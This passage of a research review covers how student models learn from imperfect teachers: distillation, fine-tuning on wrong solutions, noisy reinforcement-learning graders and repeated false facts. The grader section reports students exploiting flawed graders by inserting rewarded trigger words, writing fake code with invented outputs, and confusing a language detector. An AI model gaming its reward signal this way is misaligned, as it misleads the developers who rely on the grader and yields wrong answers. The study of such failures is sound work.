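If the true answers have an average square of 1, the student's error at any stopping time satisfies

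$$L_S \ge L_T^2$$

A teacher with an error of 0.1 can therefore have a student with an error of 0.01 at best. Marko Medvedev and colleagues had proved a similar limit in 2025. Oliveira and Paquette find that stopping training at the right time brings the student's error to within a constant factor of the limit when the true answer has a single level of complexity. When the answer combines several levels, the improvement can be smaller, because the student may also learn errors in the time it needs to learn the complex parts. These results for standard networks rely on an approximation that agrees closely with simulations.

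A student can also gain from better regularisation than its teacher had. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study this for ridge regression, which penalises large weights. If the teacher's penalty is weaker than ideal, a student can make up for it with its own. If the teacher's penalty is ideal or too strong, a student of the same kind can never do better. This student has no original labels to learn from, unlike the self-distilled students that could undo some of their teachers' shrinkage. But a student whose penalty shrinks unimportant features more than important ones can beat even a teacher with the ideal ordinary penalty.

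The teacher's labels may also lack information about part of the task. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that a linear student copies the teacher's error in full on the features it learns and filters out noise on the others. If the teacher cannot use a feature at all, the student learns not to use it either, even if it could have learned the feature from true labels.

A pretrained student can sometimes keep an ability that its teacher lacks. Moniri and Hassani analyse a task with an easy part that is specific to it and a hard part that it shares with many other tasks. The teacher can learn only the easy part. A student that learned the hard part in pretraining can learn the easy part from the teacher's labels without losing the hard one. Burns and colleagues hoped for something close to this, but in their chess experiments, some large models trained on the answers of much weaker ones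 solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without such training.

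## False rules and scattered mistakes in language-model training text

A pretrained student can use prior knowledge to resist some of its teacher's errors. A model trained from scratch can learn only from its training text, so it gives a cleaner test of the averaging argument's second premise, that the student cannot predict from the input when the teacher errs. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact*, Krestnikov trained such language models on mathematical text that contradicted itself.

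### One problem, two solutions

The text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version of the text, while in another every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

A correct solution for simplifying 3(2x + 5) − 4x, for example, multiplies out the brackets to get 6x + 15 − 4x, and then combines terms to get 2x + 15. A random error might turn the last step into 2x + 11. A solution that follows a false rule might multiply only the first term in the brackets, giving 6x + 5 − 4x and then 2x + 5. A model can learn to predict the false rule's errors, but not the random ones.

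Krestnikov measured how much of the model's probability went to the correct solution:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}$$

The sum covers every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written for that problem, an average of 12 when errors were random. Because the training text contained one correct and one wrong solution to each problem, a model that reproduced those frequencies would score 50%. A higher score means that training made the correct solution more likely than its frequency alone would.

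The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, which exaggerates any preference for correct solutions. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and, unable to tell which error a problem received, spreads the other 50% evenly over 12 wrong solutions, or about 4% each. The model has no overall preference for correct solutions, but when the correct solution is compared with any one wrong solution, it has 92% of their combined probability.

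The table gives the correct solution's share for four model sizes.

| Parameters | Random errors, against all possible wrong solutions | Random errors, against the one in the text | False rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a modest advantage over random errors. Comparing it with only one wrong solution made that advantage look three times as large. Against the false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. Its scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. On problems where both solutions were the same length, the largest model scored 49.3%.

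The very low scores of the small models in the second column are weak evidence of preference, because small models give some probability even to wrong solutions they have never seen. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the correct solution's share was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest.

In a second set of texts, each problem appeared with either a correct solution or a wrong one. The largest model's results were almost the same as before, at 59.4% for random errors and 50.1% for the false rule. With these texts, the advantage over random errors was already visible at 12 million parameters.

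### The most probable solution

An advantage of nine points above 50% is small, but the averaging argument doesn't depend on one. When half the solutions are correct and the rest are split among a dozen errors, the correct solution is by far the most common. A single false rule would be as common as the correct solution. Splitting the errors therefore helps a user who takes the most probable answer, even though it makes the usual comparison a poor test of preference.

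Krestnikov tested this by having the models solve 500 new problems, choosing the most probable character at each step. The largest model solved 52.8% after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rule. The gap was widest in factoring (70.4% versus 38.3%), while neither version solved any multi-step arithmetic problems. Even the smallest models showed a gap (31.1% versus 20.8%), although their probabilities had shown no preference for correct solutions.

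When errors follow a single false rule, the model tends to prefer whichever rule is more common, false or correct. In Krestnikov's test on the smallest model, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. These comparisons are fair because each problem has only one possible false solution. Under the margin condition, an ideal student would choose the false rule every time in both cases, so this small model followed the majority less often than the theory predicts.

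Random errors were much easier to outweigh than systematic ones. When the largest model was trained on four random errors for every correct solution, it assigned 36.1% of the probability to the correct one, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. No single wrong solution was nearly as common as the correct one.

### Errors with a learnable trigger

Errors that follow a fixed rule should act like random ones if the student cannot learn the rule, as in the earlier example of a teacher that drops carries according to a pseudorandom string. Krestnikov tested this with larger models, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Half the texts were correct. In the other half, the program added an offset to a product, and the conditions differed in how it picked the offset.

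In the learnable condition, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which offset was used from a fixed table of ten. In the unlearnable condition, the sum of all the numbers in the problem determined the error. This rule was also fixed, but no model learned it. In a third condition, the program picked errors at random. Krestnikov scored all three conditions on new problems against the same set of roughly 17 possible wrong solutions per problem. A fourth condition used one false rule with a single wrong solution per problem.

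| How the program picked the error | 418 million | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By the sum of all the numbers (not learned) | 56.1% | 54.8% | – | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By one digit (learned) | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

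The correct solution's share was above 50% when the models could not predict the error and below 50% when they could.

The size of the swing is less certain, partly because the unlearnable rule drew on a wider range of errors than the table of ten. When Krestnikov kept the table but made the rule harder to learn by using the sum of two or three digits to pick from it, the share at 474 million parameters rose from 43% to only about 49%. The conditions also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned arithmetic equally well.

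Even with a share below 50%, a model can give the correct solution more probability than the teacher's false one. At 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the wrong solution that the digit determined. The models had learned the trigger only partly, and they spread some probability over other wrong solutions. Krestnikov could not tell whether training had moved the models towards the false solutions or only made them less confident in the correct ones.

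### The withdrawn compression explanation

Krestnikov first explained the results through compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. A single false rule takes little space to store, whereas random errors have to be stored one by one. If training favours whatever takes the least space, correct solutions should gain a larger advantage as the false system becomes more complicated.

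Two experiments seemed to confirm this. In the first, the program picked one of several false rules at random for each problem. The smallest model preferred the correct solution in 47% of pairs with one rule, 79% with two and 90% with ten. But the correct solution's share of the probability, measured against all possible wrong solutions, was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The models had only divided the same amount of probability among more wrong solutions.

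The second experiment used a single false rule with a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 offsets, so that larger tables took more space to store. At 86 million parameters, as the table grew, the share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when Krestnikov counted only the wrong solution in the text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when he counted all the wrong solutions. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that the advantage grows with the complexity of the false system, as well as earlier claims that the advantage exists at every model size and that consistent errors push models below chance.

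One false rule did worse than the correct one even though it was consistent. Its table had only one offset, so it added the same number to the first product in every problem. The correct solution's share was 55.6% for the largest of these models and 62.6% for the smallest. Only one wrong solution was possible and the lengths matched, so neither splitting nor length can explain the result. Krestnikov notes that this rule leaves the rest of the solution correct, but offers no tested explanation for its weakness.

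All of this evidence comes from formal mathematics and from models far smaller than commercial ones. The effect may also depend on a model's design. When the errors were random, a 413-million-parameter model built like GPT-2 scored 51.2%, and a newer design of almost the same size scored 56.8%. On Wikipedia text with altered names, Krestnikov could measure the effect of consistent substitutions but not of random ones, because there were too many possible wrong versions to count.

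### Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained student model on worked solutions from a stronger model, usually after discarding solutions with wrong final answers. Several experiments suggest that this filtering matters less than one might expect.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They also altered the correct solutions in various ways. The table gives the student's average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

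| Training solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original student) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Correct, with 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| Correct, with 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| Correct, with all digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Correct, with all reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers improved the student two-thirds as much as training on correct ones. Most of the difference came from one test of 30 problems, on which the student solved 9 instead of 12. Shuffling the steps removed the whole gain, so the order of the steps seems to have mattered more than their accuracy.

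A larger experiment found an even smaller loss from training on wrong solutions. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, students trained only on the wrong solutions gained 94.7% as much accuracy as students trained on the correct ones. When only 512 correct solutions were available, adding five wrong ones for each raised a small student's accuracy from 20.4% to 26.4%.

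In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tried many ways of checking and filtering a teacher's answers while building a public training set. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, a 7-billion-parameter student and 31,600 examples per experiment. None of the filters improved the student significantly.

Filtering out wrong solutions may achieve little partly because it also removes hard problems, on which teachers make most of their mistakes. In *OpenCodeReasoning* (2025), a student trained on 151,251 incorrect programs scored 52.3% on a coding test, while one trained on the same number of correct programs scored 47.0%. The incorrect programs were for harder problems, so the comparison doesn't show that errors help. On a set of competition problems, *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) found that removing wrong solutions helped when the training problems were easy, but keeping them helped slightly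 when the training problems were hard.

Wrong solutions can also do much more harm. In Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues' *Shape of Thought* (2025), students sometimes learned more from model-written solutions with wrong answers than from correct human-written ones, possibly because the model-written text was closer to what the students would have written themselves. But on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, students trained on wrong solutions scored 16–21%, while those trained on correct ones scored 34–38%. The students had started with almost no ability at this puzzle, so they had little knowledge to make up for the errors.

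### Mostly correct steps

A solution with a wrong final answer can consist mostly of correct steps. Suppose a teacher writes 20-step solutions, each step has an independent 5% chance of error, and any error makes the final answer wrong. About 64% of the solutions then have wrong answers, but about 92% of the steps in those solutions are correct. Even if a student is trained only on the wrong solutions, the margin of correct over incorrect examples at each step can therefore be large.

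Li and colleagues' results with altered digits fit this account. If a random replacement can match the original, replacing 70% of digits leaves the correct digit in place 37% of the time, while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. Replacing all of them makes every digit equally likely, so the correct digit has no margin over the others. Accuracy collapsed in this experiment but not in the other two digit experiments.

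*Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (Havrilla and Iyer, 2024) found the same tolerance in a much smaller model, with 410 million parameters. The model learned to add perfectly from worked examples in which 70% of the digits were randomly wrong, but learned nothing when 90% were. When it was trained only on final answers, its accuracy fell steadily as more of the examples contained errors. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model can look back at several earlier steps, so no single wrong step matters much.

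Errors did more harm when later steps built on them, because an error that spreads leaves fewer correct steps for the student model to learn from. When the program corrupted more than half of its intermediate numbers and continued from the wrong values, the student failed at every task. Both these errors and the ones that did not spread were random, so randomness alone does not make errors harmless.

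Yu and colleagues also tested their students on the training problems to see whether the students had learned the teacher's wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6% for a student trained only on wrong solutions, nearly matching the 36.4% reached by one trained only on correct solutions. The first student had therefore not memorised most of the wrong answers. The average could still hide some problems on which the teacher kept giving the same wrong answer and the student copied it.

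Some of the improvement probably did not come from averaging. Yu and colleagues found that students gained about as much from training only on problems they could already solve. They conclude that the training mainly teaches students a method for working through problems, which they apply to what they have already learned. Such a student may not need to correct the teacher's errors, because it did not get its facts from the teacher.

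### False rules in worked solutions

Pretrained student models learn the errors in worked solutions when those errors follow one rule. Education researchers call such rules malrules, which *MalruleLib* (2026) describes as coherent but flawed procedures that a person applies consistently. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught malrules to three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters so that the models would simulate pupils with a particular misconception.

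The models first learned to solve 16 types of equation, with 2,000 correct examples of each. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned them on worked solutions containing a single false rule, such as multiplying only one of the terms in a bracket. With enough examples, the models applied the rule in over 90% of the problems it fitted, even though they had already learned the correct method. They also became worse at other types of equation, where the rule did not apply.

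Adding one correct example for every four wrong ones largely restored accuracy on the other types of equation, but the models still applied the false rule where it fitted. Liu and colleagues taught models ten false rules together, and the models stayed 93–98% accurate when asked for correct solutions. They could still reproduce each false rule, so the rules had not cancelled out.

The models needed training examples that included the steps to learn a false rule. When the examples contained only final answers, the models reproduced the rule's wrong answers less than 30% of the time, however many examples were used. An error that is systematic when the steps are shown can therefore be almost unpredictable to a student model trained only on the answers. Leaving out the steps is not a safe remedy, because models trained on ten rules this way also became worse at solving equations correctly.

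Wrong answers may share a pattern even when no single rule produces them. Ouyang and colleagues report that the quality of GPT-4o's answers fell sharply when 10% of its fine-tuning examples were wrong. A model may learn to give bad advice in general more easily than it learns any particular mistake.

None of these fine-tuning experiments varies only how predictable the errors are. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, come closest. They inserted six kinds of error into solutions to school mathematics problems and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the corrupted solutions. One kind replaced a number with a random one. Another followed a fixed rule, swapping addition with subtraction and multiplication with division. In most versions, later steps continued from the wrong result.

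When every solution contained an error, the share of problems that the model solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 43.6% to 13.8% on average. Random numbers did less damage than any of the other five kinds of error, including swapped operations. This fits the averaging argument, but predictability may not be the reason, because miscalculations of random size also did more damage than random numbers. When a sum contains a random number, the student still trains on correct arithmetic.

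The loss was much larger than in Li and colleagues' or Yu and colleagues' experiments. School problems have short solutions, so one error that carries through can spoil most of the steps, and a small student model has less knowledge to rely on. Reinforcement learning with the true answers reversed the damage, and Misra and colleagues' models then solved about 60% of the problems, almost regardless of which errors they had learned from.

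## Teachers that grade the student's own answers

A teacher that writes worked solutions makes its mistakes before the student starts training, so the student can't affect how often they occur. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers and the teacher only grades them, so how often the teacher errs depends on what the student writes. If a grader accepts every answer that contains a certain word, even wrong ones, it makes few mistakes while the student rarely uses that word. But each mistake rewards the student for using the word, so the student uses it more often and the grader makes more mistakes.

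In the methods discussed here, the student usually writes several answers to each question, and the grader gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The training software then converts the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If only one of four answers earns a reward, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the question.

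### Delay, plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) compares random and systematic grading errors. In the paper, an error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it depends on the question and on what the student wrote. A student can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

Egashira and colleagues had the students add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so they could measure the students' true accuracy while training them with a faulty grader. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new questions per step.

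Some graders accepted wrong answers or rejected correct ones at random. Others rejected correct answers that contained a formatting mark for displayed formulas, or accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct answer or contained a particular word. The table gives the students' accuracy on new sums.

| Grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
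| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points short at the end when the grader rejected half its correct answers. Systematically rejecting correct answers that contained a formatting mark also delayed learning, until the students stopped using the mark and the grader judged them correctly. Even a grader that rejected every answer in English, and so almost every correct answer at first, only slowed the students down. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat certain English words that caused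 the software to misidentify the language. Students cannot avoid false rejections this way if the grader rejects every answer to a whole type of question.

False acceptances did lasting damage. When the grader accepted answers that were nearly right, by about step 50 almost all the students' wrong answers were close enough to pass. Nearly every answer then earned the same reward, so the students had little left to learn from and their accuracy stopped rising. Accuracy plateaued similarly with the "Certainly" grader, whose students opened with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly.

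The "python" grader made accuracy collapse because using the word also changed how the students answered. They wrote what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. For the sum above, one student gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

These patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3. The same grader can affect another student differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that grader did not harm it. But a grader that accepted nearly right answers made its accuracy collapse at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%.

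### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

The grader that rejected English initially marked almost all correct answers wrong, but the students recovered. Egashira and colleagues also saw complete collapse with a grader that initially accepted very few wrong answers.

In another test, they halved the range of nearly right answers that the grader accepted, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. This grader made fewer errors at first than the one that accepted both, but its students did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors keep moving the student further from the truth, without errors in the opposite direction to pull it back.

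To find out what does predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues trained about 60 copies of OLMo3-7B, each with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular three-token phrase. They measured how common the phrase was before training and the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to answers containing it. This average is positive if those answers tend to be better than the student's other answers to the same questions.

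| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Average true advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarding phrases that tended to appear in correct answers led to a plateau, while rewarding those that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse if the phrases were common. Rare phrases of the second kind did little harm because the student stopped using them. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the student rewarded for it learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. With a small set of known correct answers, a developer could measure before training how common a phrase is and how often it appears in correct answers, but only after working out which phrases the grader wrongly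 rewards.

### Errors that occur only some of the time

Egashira and colleagues also tested systematic errors that occurred only some of the time. When the "python" grader accepted 80% of the wrong answers containing that word, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. The Qwen student began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps, though it did not reach full accuracy. At 50%, the students did not exploit the error, and training was nearly as good as with a perfect grader. The plateaus caused by "Certainly" and by nearly right answers also became milder as the errors became less frequent.

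A simple calculation suggests why. If answers containing "python" are always wrong, their average reward is the rate at which the grader accepts them. The average reward for other answers is the student's accuracy on them. If the grader always accepts "python", no other answer can earn more. If it accepts "python" 80% of the time, ordinary arithmetic earns more once the student gets over 80% of sums right, which both students could do with a perfect grader. If it accepts "python" half the time, the student only needs to get over half of the sums right.

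Errors therefore fall on a continuum from random to systematic, as they did with Teacher C, who dropped some share of carries. Teacher C's threshold was always 50%, but the grader's depends on how accurate the student can become without the trigger. A student that could never get more than 40% of sums right would do better by exploiting a grader that accepts "python" half the time.

Occasional correct grading can also help. Using a perfect grader for one step in ten mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using one every second step. In most cases the students kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

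### The theory of random grading errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse graders whose errors are random. Their theory depends mainly on the difference between two rates:

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

If $p$ is the probability that the student answers a question wrongly, then in the simplest case it changes over time as

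$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers become rarer. If it is zero, the student drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. $J$ plays the same part here as the margin does for written labels. A grader that rejects 70% of correct answers can still work if it accepts no wrong ones, because $J$ is then 0.3.

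Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write programs. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the test problems.

| Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | $J$ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

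False acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same $J$, which the formula may explain. On a question that the student gets right 12.8% of the time, $\sigma$ is 0.44 for the grader that accepts 70% of wrong programs and 0.19 for the one that rejects 70% of correct programs. The student should therefore learn about 2.3 times as fast from the grader that rejects correct programs. Once the student is right more than half the time, it should learn faster from the grader that accepts wrong ones.

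The theory also predicts that every grader with a positive $J$ leads to the same final accuracy and that noise affects only how fast the student learns. Rad and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle this, because they stopped training after two passes through the data, when the students' accuracies were still far apart. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the prediction with small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The accuracy gap caused by a noisy grader persisted even when the models wrote many more answers per question.

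The theory can fail when errors are systematic because $J$ doesn't stay constant. If a grader accepts all correct answers, but also wrong ones that contain the trigger word, and only 1% of wrong answers contain it, $J$ starts at 0.99. It falls to zero if the student learns to put the word in every answer.

### How much noise students tolerate

Estimates of how much noise a student can tolerate vary widely. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions. With rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. At 50%, training collapsed.

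Reversing the rewards for all the answers to a question flips the sign of each answer's advantage without changing its size. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, point out that if this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. At $p = 0.4$, the average advantage is a fifth of its correct size and still has the correct sign.

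When Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write code with 10% noise, flipping the rewards of individual answers did more harm than flipping all of a question's test results together, the opposite of what Lv and colleagues expected. The model's final score was 0.863 with individual flips and 0.883 with whole-question flips, compared with 0.884 without noise. One possible reason is that flipping every reward for a question leaves equal rewards equal. If all eight answers are wrong and the grader accepts only one, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 despite being wrong. Most of these comparisons rest on only one or two training runs.

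Flipping whole questions lowered the average by no more than one point at noise levels up to 20%, by about two points at 30%, and by much more at 40%. The student's best score was 0.900 with real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter language model as the grader, and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

Random errors do less harm in training than in choosing among finished answers. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested the same graders in both uses with a 1-billion-parameter model. When the grader flipped 10% of its verdicts, two training runs kept 91% and 106% of the improvement that a perfect grader gave, but picking the best-graded of 32 answers kept only 57% of the possible improvement. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, while a single false acceptance can decide which answer gets picked. Averaging did not help when the grader checked only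 an answer's format, and training then kept just 30% and 16% of the improvement.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the reports of high tolerance to errors. Earlier work had found that a model could learn mathematics almost as well when every reference answer was wrong. Zhu and Kang checked that dataset and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. A model trained on only the remaining wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for formatting.

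They also object that real graders usually apply fixed rules, so their errors don't vary at random. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, the grader always rejects the correct answer and accepts the same wrong one. $J$ is then negative for that question if the student sometimes gives that wrong answer.

The results of the two papers are closer than their conclusions suggest. In Zhu and Kang's tests, making half the reference answers wrong lowered MATH-500 scores by a little over three points, even with training methods designed to resist noise. Lv and colleagues found a drop of almost four points with 40% noise. The comparison is rough because the models and training methods differed. Real errors did more harm in Zhu and Kang's test on turning questions into database queries. They found mistakes in 372 of 600 human-written reference queries, and training on the uncorrected set lowered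 accuracy by 5–12%.

How much noise a student tolerates also depends on what it already knows. Lv and colleagues' model reached 70.2% on MATH-500 when they rewarded it only for phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, though its accuracy later declined. Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at mathematics, tolerated much less noise. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that, across mathematics and logic tasks, models could improve with meaningless rewards only on tasks that suited them. High tolerance in such experiments is therefore weak evidence that the student has averaged out the grader's errors.

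### Teachers that score every token

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token of the student's text instead of giving the whole answer one grade. If the student gave a token probability $\pi_S$ and the teacher would have given it $\pi_T$, the token's advantage is

$$A = \log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_S}$$

A token to which the student gave 50% and the teacher 10% gets an advantage of −1.61, so training makes it less likely.

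The teacher has to score text that it would not have written. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026), the student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teachers were larger Qwen3 models. Ding and Zhang called a score noisy if it was negative on a correct final answer or positive on a wrong one. The share of noisy scores was 30.6% with a teacher of 4 billion parameters, 34.7% with one of 30 billion and 50.6% with one of 235 billion. The largest teacher gave negative scores to 97.8% of correct answers and 96.6% of wrong ones, so the sign of its score carried almost no information about correctness.

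A score can be negative even when the teacher would have given the same answer. If the student assigns a probability of 99.9% to a correct answer and the teacher assigns it 99%, the score is slightly negative.

Ding and Zhang then trained one student on all the texts, one on only the texts whose final answers had noisy scores, and one on only the rest. All three improved by about the same amount on AIME 2024. The final answer is only a small part of a long solution, so a text with a noisy score on its final answer could still have had useful scores elsewhere.

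Further tests suggested that much of the teacher's information was unnecessary. Training on only the 20% of tokens that the student considered least likely worked about as well as training on all of them. Giving each of those tokens a fixed advantage of −0.5, with no teacher, also worked about as well, but a fixed advantage of +0.2 destroyed the student's ability to write. Ding and Zhang infer that the improvement comes largely from making the student's unlikely tokens even less likely. This resembles lowering the student's sampling temperature and needs no correct information from the teacher. The evidence for this comes mainly from one small student on one test.

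Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, give a theoretical reason why a noisy teacher can be more useful for scoring than for writing. In their model, the teacher follows a correct policy but makes a random error with probability $\eta$ at each step. If the student learns only from texts the teacher wrote, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to

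$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. With errors on 5% of steps, this factor is about 190 for 100 steps and about $2\times10^{22}$ for 1,000. Only 0.6% of 100-step texts would contain no error, and in the worst case, everything after the first error is useless for learning the later steps. If the teacher instead shows what it would do at each point in the student's own text, the number grows at most with the square of the length.

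These results assume that the student's training method takes the type and rate of errors into account. If they are unknown, Sriraman and colleagues assume that there is one correct token at each step and that no single wrong token receives more than a share $\rho$ of the errors. Their method then works if

$$1-\eta > \eta\rho$$

The left side is the lowest probability the teacher can give the correct token, and the right side is the highest it can give any wrong token, so this is the margin condition for each token. As with written labels, the amount of data needed grows as one over the square of the difference between the two sides.

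In their method, the student writes its most probable token at each step, whereas standard on-policy distillation samples the student's text. This made a large difference when students were trained to add 31 numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 7. The teacher had a 20% chance of an error at each token, and after its first error it wrote only random tokens. Standard on-policy distillation failed completely, even after more than a million queries to the teacher, while students trained with the new method reached perfect accuracy.

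Sriraman and colleagues also trained a small Gemma 3 model on school mathematics problems. At a temperature of 4, its teacher got every test problem wrong, and so did students trained by the standard methods, but one version of the new method taught the student to solve some of them. Raising the temperature makes a teacher's answers more random without changing which token is most probable at each step, so a student could still recover that token. If the teacher's most probable token were itself wrong, scoring more of the student's text would reinforce the error.

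## False facts repeated with confidence

A student can correct a teacher's errors in addition because every sum follows the same rule. No rule connects one person's birth year with another's, so a student can't correct birth years in this way. For each person, the student has only what the teacher wrote about that person and what it learned in earlier training.

### Facts that follow no rule

The averaging argument relies on pooling similar cases, but a student can learn an isolated fact only by memorising it. Suppose a teacher answers 1,000 questions and gets 20% of them wrong. The table gives the score of an ideal student trained on those answers.

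| Teacher's answers | Sums | Birth years |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question, random errors | 100% | 80% |
| 100 answers per question, new random errors each time | 100% | 100% |
| 100 answers per question, the same wrong answer every time on a random 20% of questions | 100% | 80% |
| Errors follow a rule the student can learn | 80% | 80% |

A student of birth years therefore needs several answers about the same person, and the wrong answers must differ from each other.

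Few facts are completely isolated. A composer who published a symphony in 1865 was not born in 1860, and one who died in 1910 at 67 was born in 1842 or 1843. Related facts like these can rule out some wrong birth years, but they seldom determine the right one.

Suppose a developer's training data contain 500 differently worded sentences giving the birth year of a little-known composer born in 1843. In the scattered case, 150 sentences give the correct year and the other 350 are split evenly among 35 wrong years. In the consistent case, all 500 give 1847.

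In the scattered case, an ideal student that knows nothing else about the composer gives the correct year, 1843, a probability of 30% and each wrong year 2%, so its most probable answer is right even though 70% of the sentences are wrong. In the consistent case, it gives the wrong year, 1847, a probability of 100%. The different wordings only make the student more likely to give that year however someone phrases the question.

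The developer's method can turn scattered errors into consistent ones. Suppose the teacher gives each year as often as in the scattered case, but the developer samples only one answer and writes 500 paraphrases of it. There is a 70% chance that all 500 sentences state the same wrong year.

### What false statements do to known facts

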